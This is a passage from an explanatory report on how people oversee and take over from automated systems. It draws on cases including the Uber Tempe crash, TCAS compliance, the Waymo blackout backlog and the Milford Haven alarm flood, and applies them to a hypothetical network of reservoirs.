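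At the reservoir, that difference could matter more than speed. Suppose one operator responds within five minutes but decides that the level gauge is faulty, then realises the mistake two hours later and opens the gates. Another takes 30 minutes to respond and opens the gates straight away. Each hour of delay raises the peak by 36 cm, so the first operator adds 75 cm and the second adds 18 cm, yet a test that timed only the initial response would rate the first operator higher.

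### When heavier automation fails

At the reservoir, software could display the rainfall, forecast the inflow, recommend a release or set the gates itself. Each increase in automation makes the operator's routine work easier but may make a software failure harder to handle. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

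Three of them had tested the idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, all of which predate today's learned forecasters. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions of the system from least to most automated and also ranked people's results with each version. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two rankings are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and around 0 if they are unrelated.

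| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau with heavier automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

As the idea predicts, more automation improved routine performance but worsened performance after a failure. The trade-off was much stronger in experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. Tau there was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure. At the reservoir, this is the step from showing an operator the inflow forecast to recommending a release. People who still choose the action themselves seem to understand the situation better.

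This is of limited use as guidance for designers because the −0.90 comes from only two experiments. The other four in that group didn't measure performance after a failure. The rankings also don't account for the size of each effect, and most participants were students.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, instead tested licensed nuclear crews, who worked through realistic procedures in a full simulator of their control room with different amounts of computer support. The crews had better situation awareness with more automation and handled failures no worse. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be careful about applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex workplaces.

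Wickens and colleagues object that the experiment didn't test their claim. A valve in the simulated plant failed, but the computer support kept working, so it is not surprising that more support did no harm. The awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values. With eight crews in each test condition, the experiment could also have missed a real effect. However, the operators' own ratings suggested that heavier automation left them less aware of what was happening.

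The objection about the valve is strong. When a forecaster is badly wrong in a record storm, the support itself has failed, and the nuclear crews never faced that. But nobody has shown that the laboratory effect is as strong in real control rooms, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open.

Results from a railway signalling simulator are also encouraging. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe reports that workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions, and that performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. Railway disruptions are again different from automation failures, but they are more common.

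### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and its cabin camera:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards a phone. |
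| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the woman, and the software labels her a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The label keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an imminent collision but withholds braking for one second. |
| 1 | The operator looks up. |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer. |

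The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). Its software forecast each object's path from the object's recent movement and an assumed goal, such as staying in a traffic lane. Whenever the software changed its label for her, it discarded the record of her movement, and it had no goal to assign to pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. A wrong forecast therefore contributed to the crash, although it is unclear whether any part of the forecaster was learned.

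Uber's engineers added the one-second pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They relied on the operator to handle real emergencies, but the car gave no alert when the pause began. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the crash, less than a tenth of the average takeover time in the driving studies.

The operator was streaming a television show and spent 34 percent of the driving time looking down. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor supervision of its operators and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors.

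Some circumstances made complacency likely. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. Five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, and supervisors rarely looked at the cabin videos. Afterwards, Uber returned to two operators and installed cameras that raise an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the car sounded an alert because its automation was disengaging, and the same operator took control three seconds later. That is close to the average in the driving studies. People who cannot monitor automation reliably may still respond well to a clear alert, provided that the system detects the problem in time, which a learned forecaster often doesn't.

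The Volvo's own emergency braking, a simpler automatic system, would probably have saved the woman, but Uber switched it off during tests because its radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. With ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three.

### Pilots and collision warnings

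Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which projects the paths of nearby aircraft using fixed rules rather than a learned model. If it predicts a possible collision, it issues a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb. Pilots train for these advisories and are expected to begin a standard response within five seconds. This should be an easy kind of takeover, because the pilots are also told what to do.

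Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, used a year of radar data to check how pilots respond to TCAS advisories. They work for EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic. The data covered more than nine million flight hours and contained 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds.

Judging a response was hard because even a perfect one falls slightly short of the required vertical speed after eight seconds. A pilot in level flight who gets an instruction to descend has five seconds to react, and the aircraft then needs 3.1 seconds to reach the required 1,500 feet per minute. Michalski and Drozdowski used one method that compared the aircraft's vertical speed with published limits and another that allowed for the reaction time and acceleration.

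By either method, no more than 33 percent of responses to instructions to climb or descend were correct, even when the researchers checked later than the eight-second mark. By the more lenient method, about 40 percent were too weak and about 5 percent went in the opposite direction. When TCAS strengthened or reversed its first instruction, pilots responded incorrectly more than half the time.

Pilots did better with other advisories, such as those to stop climbing. Drozdowski and Michalski report in *What's going on up there?* that pilots followed 38 percent of all advisories. Some pilots responded late, so the share was much higher 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots still flew almost a third of all advisories incorrectly.

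Full compliance is also a demanding standard. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) found that pilots complied for an average of 96.6 percent of an advisory's duration, but from start to finish in only 68 percent of runs. The radar study can't show why pilots deviated, and pilots who could see the other aircraft may have thought a gentle manoeuvre was enough. Still, the aircraft passed further apart when pilots followed the instructions correctly, so the deviations reduced safety.

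### An insulin pump that kept handing back control

Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first commercial hybrid insulin pump, shows how frequent handovers affect users over months. US regulators approved it in 2016 for people with type 1 diabetes. In automatic mode, it adjusted background insulin every few minutes using readings from a glucose sensor, but users still entered their meals. It used conventional feedback control, with limits based on the user's recent insulin needs, and not a learned forecaster of the kind described here.

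The pump left automatic mode when glucose stayed very high, when it had delivered its maximum or minimum dose for hours, or when it could not rely on the sensor. These were sensible safety rules, but after each exit the user had to measure glucose from a finger prick, fix the problem and restart automatic mode, sometimes in the middle of the night.

Lal, Basina and colleagues (2019) followed 79 users in *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*. At least 28 percent had stopped using automatic mode within three months, and 33 percent had stopped by one year. Of those 26 people, 16 gave sensor problems as the reason. Alarms and sensor calibration were major complaints.

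People who used automatic mode more had better long-term glucose levels, so those who gave up may have lost a benefit. The study was small and doesn't separate the effect of the handovers from the general nuisance of the sensor. But it does suggest that users may handle every request correctly and still decide the system isn't worth the trouble, which an experiment lasting an hour can't show. Staff at Taum Sauk similarly raised the probes that kept stopping their pumps.

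### What false alarms do to the response

In the laboratory, people tend to answer alarms about as often as the alarms are genuine. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were genuine. *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* reports that about 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to that percentage. The rest answered nearly all of the alarms or nearly none.

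This habit would change the best setting for the reservoir's detector of unfamiliar inputs. The next table is based on the alarm figures calculated earlier and the assumption that the operator matches in the same way and cannot tell true alarms from false ones.

| False alarm rate | True alarms a year | Share of alarms that are true | True alarms answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.9 | 2% | 0.2 |
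| 1% | 9.5 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 8.1 | 48% | 3.9 |
| 0.01% | 6.0 | 87% | 5.2 |

The most sensitive detector flags nearly all of the unfamiliar hours, but the operator acts on almost none of them. The operator gives more attention to the hours that need it with the least sensitive detector than with any other, even though that detector misses four in ten unfamiliar hours.

Experienced staff don't always behave like the students. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 conflict alerts from actual operations at American air traffic control centres, about 45 percent of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts overall, but showed no sign of ignoring true ones or responding more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

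Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses responding to patient-monitor alarms in a children's hospital. About 87 percent of the alarms in intensive care and 99 percent of those on an ordinary ward needed no action. The more of these unnecessary alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next alarm.

One likely reason for the difference is that controllers were already watching the aircraft involved, so they could dismiss a false alert at a glance, while a nurse in another room had to walk over to check. An operator with rain gauges and river levels on screen is like the controller, but one at home with a phone is closer to the nurse and needs an alarm that is right much more often.

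### What helps people take over

Training has the most direct evidence behind it. In Pritchett and Fleming's experiment, a training programme improved how pilots followed collision advisories, while a change to the traffic display made no significant difference. But many pilots don't get enough training. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, training covers the less common advisories, in which one aircraft has to cross the other's altitude, only about 30 percent of the time.

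Bainbridge recommended letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. A basic simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators should also practise general ways of diagnosing faults. Dam operators could replay old storms with errors deliberately added to the forecast and decide for themselves how much water to release. Bainbridge noted that the most successful automation may need the largest investment in training, because its operators rarely have to intervene.

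Displays that show operators what the automation is doing have a more uneven record. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested them with nuclear operators. The displays helped when the automation controlled individual components, such as a valve. The benefit did not reappear in a further experiment where the automation carried out whole procedures. A learned controller that plans twelve hours of gate movements is more like automation that carries out whole procedures.

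Showing how confident the automation is can also help. *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving* (Helldin, Falkman and colleagues, 2013) tested this with drivers in a simulated automated car. Drivers who could see the car's estimate of its own ability took over faster when they had to, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. The benefit depends on the estimate being right. If five LSTMs all give a forecast that is about 200 m³/s too low, displaying their agreement would reassure the operator when they may need to take over.

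Bainbridge advised leaving the response to automation when a failure unfolds within seconds, and not building the plant if automation can't respond and a failure would be unacceptable. Airbus has taken a step in this direction with one function that helps crews fly TCAS advisories and another that reduces the number of advisories they receive. When Pritchett and Fleming tested automatic execution of the advisories, more runs achieved full compliance, but compliance became much worse for climbs that crossed the other aircraft's altitude.

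A dam gives the operator more time, so its designers could have the guardrail start opening the gates at once and let the operator decide whether to stop them. If the operator were slow or absent, the farms would lose some water, but the dam would stay safe.

### When a person and an AI do better together

Even a well-informed operator can make a good forecast worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that compared people working with an AI system, people alone and the AI alone. On average, people did better with the AI than without it, but the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

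When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. People who are good at a task seem to be better at judging when to trust the AI.

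Explanations and confidence scores from the AI made no significant difference on average, which is another reason not to expect too much from displays. Most of the experiments tested separate decisions rather than hours of monitoring, so they provide little evidence about complacency. They date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has improved greatly since then, so overruling it on familiar cases is probably a mistake more often now.

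An unfamiliar storm may reverse the order, because the operator may have information that the model lacks. An operator who has seen the burnt hills above the reservoir has good reason to expect more water than the LSTM predicts. There is much less reason to change a forecast only because it is surprising. PJM's staff made their forecast for 24 December worse by lowering it because demand had been low on a single day.

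## What happens when many calls for help arrive at once?

Calls for help tend to come in clusters, because one storm or power cut can make conditions unfamiliar for many automated systems at once. An operator who is idle on most days can then fall hours behind. When a blackout hit San Francisco in December 2025, driverless taxis sent remote staff more questions than they could answer, and stalled cars delayed an ambulance and blocked fire crews. The most reliable protection is for each machine to take a safe default action when nobody answers, although an action that is safe for one machine can do harm when hundreds take it together.

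### Forty reservoirs and one operator

Suppose one operator's desk, staffed day and night, looks after 40 reservoirs like the invented one, and each alarm takes 10 minutes to deal with. The detector described earlier raises about 97 alarms a year at each site, so the desk gets about 3,880. Dealing with them takes about 647 hours, or about 7 percent of the year.

One operator would seem to be more than enough if alarms at different sites were independent and came at random moments. A call would then wait 24 seconds on average. The operator can deal with six calls an hour, and more than six would arrive in the same hour only about once in 250 years.

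Neighbouring reservoirs have similar weather, so a storm that breaks records at one will probably break them at many. They may also share a forecaster, an alarm threshold and a supplier of weather data, and a fault in any of these could set off every detector at once. Learned forecasters can go wrong together, as most of the grid operators' load forecasts did in Winter Storm Elliott.

If calls arrive from all 40 reservoirs at once, the operator finishes the last case after 400 minutes, but the worst-case flood lasts only 360. The table assumes that every reservoir is at its trip level of 97.48 m when the flood begins and its gates stay at normal release until the operator has dealt with its call.

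| Place in the queue | Operator finishes after | Rise in the water | Peak level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 minutes | 2.58 m | 100.06 m |
| 10th | 100 minutes | 3.12 m | 100.60 m |
| 20th | 200 minutes | 3.72 m | 101.20 m |
| 30th | 300 minutes | 4.32 m | 101.80 m |
| 40th | 400 minutes | 4.32 m | 101.80 m |

The gates take an hour to open, so from the 30th reservoir onwards they open too late to release any extra water during the flood. A reservoir left at normal release for six hours rises 4.32 m, more than its margin of 2.52 m. Even the first reservoir passes 100 m, because that margin allows no time for a human decision. Lowering the trip level to allow a 30-minute wait would protect only the first three reservoirs.

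Repeated alarms would lengthen the queue. The detector checks the inputs every hour and catches 95 percent of unfamiliar ones, so about 38 of the 40 sites would call for help every hour of the storm. Each hour's calls would add more than six hours of work.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, almost a third of the utility's customers there, Fortune reported. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Driverless taxis run by Waymo began to stop at intersections with their hazard lights on.

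Waymo's software does the driving, but in unclear situations the car can send a question to a remote agent, who advises it and doesn't steer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* gives the company's account of the power outage. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but occasionally send an agent a request to confirm that the chosen action is the safest. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. The slow replies added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmation check as a precaution during its early deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages.

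Waymo paused the service that evening, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Service resumed the next afternoon.

City officials questioned the company at a public hearing on 2 March 2026. According to a summary by the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), people had to retrieve stalled cars by hand at least 63 times, and emergency workers moved at least two cars themselves. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

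City dispatchers also had to wait when they called Waymo. They called the company's hotline for emergency services 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The same event overloaded both the agents who advise the cars and the staff who answer the phone.

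Accounts differ on how many cars stalled. The transportation authority's summary gives more than 1,500 cars. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, based on Waymo's data. The count of stoppages seems more plausible than the count of cars, because Fortune put Waymo's San Francisco fleet in the hundreds and one car can stop several times. If every stoppage happened at a dark signal, there was about one stoppage for every four or five signals the cars crossed.

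Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent, close to the 40 reservoirs per operator in the example. But nobody outside the company can calculate how busy those agents are, because that also depends on how often cars ask for help and how long each answer takes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters to seven driverless-vehicle companies, found that all seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

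Markey's report also criticises Waymo for using agents in the Philippines, partly because signals take 250 milliseconds to travel between them and the cars, compared with 150 for agents in the United States. The delay hardly mattered in the blackout, because a two-minute stoppage is almost 500 times as long as 250 milliseconds.

### What outside experts concluded

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called it an "operational management failure", because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once, and thought the company should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. An earthquake could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking roads that emergency crews need.

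Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Cummings and Koopman favour extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size.

The industry classifies a car as level 4 if it can bring itself to a safe stop without human help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that a car may belong in a lower class if, while waiting for help, it simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone had to free them in the right order. That is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case. A poor method of sorting and assigning requests can also make delays much longer than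 a staff shortage would.

Smith's argument weakens Koopman's conclusion that the software was not at fault. More agents would have shortened the queue, but the cars were built to stay stopped in the road until they received an answer.

### What Waymo changed

According to Wang, Waymo can now send one message to the whole fleet during a regional power cut, so cars no longer need to send a query about each dark signal. The company also told the city that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, given its hotline staff more training and set up a way to rank problems by urgency. It declined to say how many people it had added.

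A California law gave driverless-car companies until 1 July 2026 to set up a phone line that connects emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds. This requirement addresses the 53-minute wait, but KQED's description of the law includes no time limit for answering requests for help from the cars.

In July 2026, idling Waymos ran out of battery in holiday gridlock and blocked San Francisco traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). The company seems to have acted earlier when heavy rain flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, it tracked the approaching storm, reduced its fleet beforehand and paused the service at about 11 a.m. One car still blocked a flooded intersection, and the water disabled another. Taking cars off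 the road early is sensible because it prevents calls for help, but it also meant that the storm didn't test whether the agents could now cope with a surge.

During the blackout, the cars handled thousands of dark signals without trouble, and nothing suggests that a learned forecast of the kind described earlier went wrong. The blackout is therefore evidence about escalation rather than LSTMs. A dam could face the same queueing problem, in which requests for help arrive faster than people can answer them.

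### A wrong answer about a school bus

A quick answer can also be wrong. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, and Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stay stopped. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes this to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After the release, the software in some cars that had stopped for a bus classified them as being in its way, and they drove on. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025 and reported no collisions.

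On 12 January 2026, after that update, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a bus that was picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car asked a remote agent whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent wrongly replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. There was no crash. These findings are preliminary.

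The NTSB doesn't mention a backlog that morning, and the agent was in Michigan, so neither a surge in calls nor an overseas call centre is an obvious explanation for the agent's dangerous advice. The companies later assured Markey's office that their cars would ignore such advice, but this car had followed it. The car had already done the right thing by stopping, so asking for help made the outcome worse.

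One remedy is to make it harder for an operator's answer to reduce caution than to increase it. At the hypothetical reservoir, a single operator could open the gates early, but keeping them shut when the water is above the trip level would require confirmation from a second person or an independent gauge.

It is unclear how many of the other incidents involved remote staff. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator, NHTSA, opened a further investigation into 2,895 cars in November 2026 because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. NHTSA is trying to establish the causes, among other things.

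### Alarm floods in control rooms

Industrial operators have faced sudden surges of alarms for decades. On 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disturbed the whole Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. *Explosion et incendies*, a summary by the Belgian government safety directorate Direction risques chimiques, reports that all but one of the refinery's units were out of operation by the end of the morning.

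In the remaining unit, a low liquid level triggered an alarm and several valves closed. One stayed shut after the level recovered, although the control room's display showed it as open, so pumps kept pushing flammable liquid into a vessel with a closed outlet (FABIG, *Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven, UK, 24 July 1994*). Operators eventually tried to send the excess to the flare, which burns off unwanted gas, but it was overloaded. A corroded pipe gave way and released about 20 tonnes of vapour and liquid, which exploded. Process Engineering's *Luck helped mitigate Texaco fire* puts the cost of rebuilding at about £48 million. The explosion injured 26 people and the fires burned for two days, according to Process Engineering's *Lightning strike leads to fines* (2000).

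Two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to the full investigation by HSE, the British safety regulator. HSE's later summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, concludes that the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also blames displays that gave no overview of the process, poor maintenance, a change to the plant whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running. The flood of alarms was therefore one of several causes, but it came when the operators most needed to notice that one valve was shut.

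A plant should have no more alarms than its operator can effectively monitor, according to a summary from IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body. In 1999, EEMUA, a British association of industrial companies, set numerical benchmarks in its Publication 191. In normal operation, an average of less than one alarm every 10 minutes is very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. After a major upset, an operator should be able to manage up to 10 alarms in the first 10 minutes, but more than 100 is definitely too many. The later standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 use a similar threshold, with an alarm flood starting when one operator receives more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes.

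In normal operation, the 40 reservoirs raise one alarm every two and a quarter hours, which is well within the limit. In a regional storm, they exceed the limit of 10 alarms in 10 minutes by a factor of about four. Even 10 would be too many here, because each alarm takes 10 minutes to deal with, while the limits suit alarms that an operator can handle in about a minute.

### Designing for a surge

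The first safeguard is a default that works when nobody answers. If each dam opens its gates at the trip level and the operator can only stop or reverse this, a 400-minute queue wastes water but doesn't endanger any dam. As a compromise, each site could have a trip level of 97.30 m and a timer, so that it waits 30 minutes for an answer and then opens its gates by itself. In a regional storm, the operator would decide for three reservoirs in that time, and the other 37 would open their gates automatically.

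Waymo's cars also had a default, which was to stop and wait. This does little harm when one car does it on a quiet street, but more when hundreds do it across a city. Dams could have a similar problem. If five of the reservoirs drain into the same river, opening all their gates adds 1,000 m³/s to it. A sixth reservoir downstream could then receive more than the 500 m³/s that its own trip level allows for. Engineers therefore have to test the default at all the sites together, and may need to start some releases earlier so that the river can carry them.

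Grouping related alarms shortens the queue. If the 40 reservoirs lie in five river basins, software could present the storm as five cases, which the operator could finish in 50 minutes. It could also hold back the hourly repeats unless something has changed. Waymo's message to the whole fleet is a form of grouping, since it answers a question once instead of hundreds of times. A group can hide a site with a different problem, such as a jammed gate, so the display should list any site that doesn't fit the pattern. Grouping also spreads mistakes further, since a wrong message to the fleet would affect every car that received it, while the wrong answer about the school bus affected one.

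Staffing has to match the busiest hour rather than the average one. Handling 40 simultaneous calls within 30 minutes takes 14 operators, and few owners would pay for that many when each would be busy for about 0.5 percent of the year. A cheaper plan is to call in extra staff when forecasters issue a storm warning, or to share operators with a region that has different weather. Sharing has limits, though. A blackout in one city overwhelmed Waymo's agents, even though they serve cars in several cities.

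Operators can also reduce the number of urgent calls beforehand, as Waymo did in November 2026. A reservoir that nobody attends to during the flood needs 1.80 m more room than its margin provides. With an ordinary inflow, fully open gates make that much room in five hours. The gates take an hour to open, so six hours' warning would be enough to keep even the last reservoir in the queue below 100 m.

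Drills can show whether these measures work if they simulate a surge of calls rather than a single alarm. The dam's owner could replay one regional storm at all 40 sites at once and measure how long the last call waits, which an average would hide. The drill should include phone calls from the police and fire services, because a hotline can fail at the same time as other systems. Smith notes that in late 2024, about a year before the blackout, a federal advisory committee recommended scenario planning and emergency plans for transport. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had also called for plans that account for remote assistants being overwhelmed.

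### What official guidance and the law ask for

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, with seven other agencies, published voluntary guidance on AI in industrial plants. It advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. It also warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. Owners should know a system's ratio of false alarms to true ones.

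The agencies' advice to keep a person in the loop could, by itself, create the kind of queue that stalled Waymo's cars. But they also tell owners to set thresholds at which a plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Returning to conventional automation doesn't require anyone to respond, so at the reservoir it would have the same effect as the fixed trip rule.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is binding only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A learned controller at a water-supply dam could well count as high-risk, while a forecasting model that only advises staff might not. Driverless cars come mainly under separate vehicle-approval law.

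Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

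| Design response | December 2025 guidance | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Safe default when nobody answers | Failsafes, and thresholds for returning to non-AI control | A safe halt that a person can trigger |
| Grouping of related alarms | Warns about alarm errors but doesn't mention grouping | No specific rule |
| Staffing for a surge | No specific advice | Competent, trained overseers, but no minimum number |
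| Drills | Maintain manual skills and plan for AI failures | Training, but no drills for a surge |

Under the Act's original timetable, these requirements apply to critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A postponement takes effect only once the European Parliament and the Council adopt it, so owners should check the Act's current text before relying on the later dates.

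Both documents mainly consider one system and the people who oversee it. The owner of the 40 reservoirs could therefore comply on paper by giving every site a stop button and having the same well-trained person oversee all 40.
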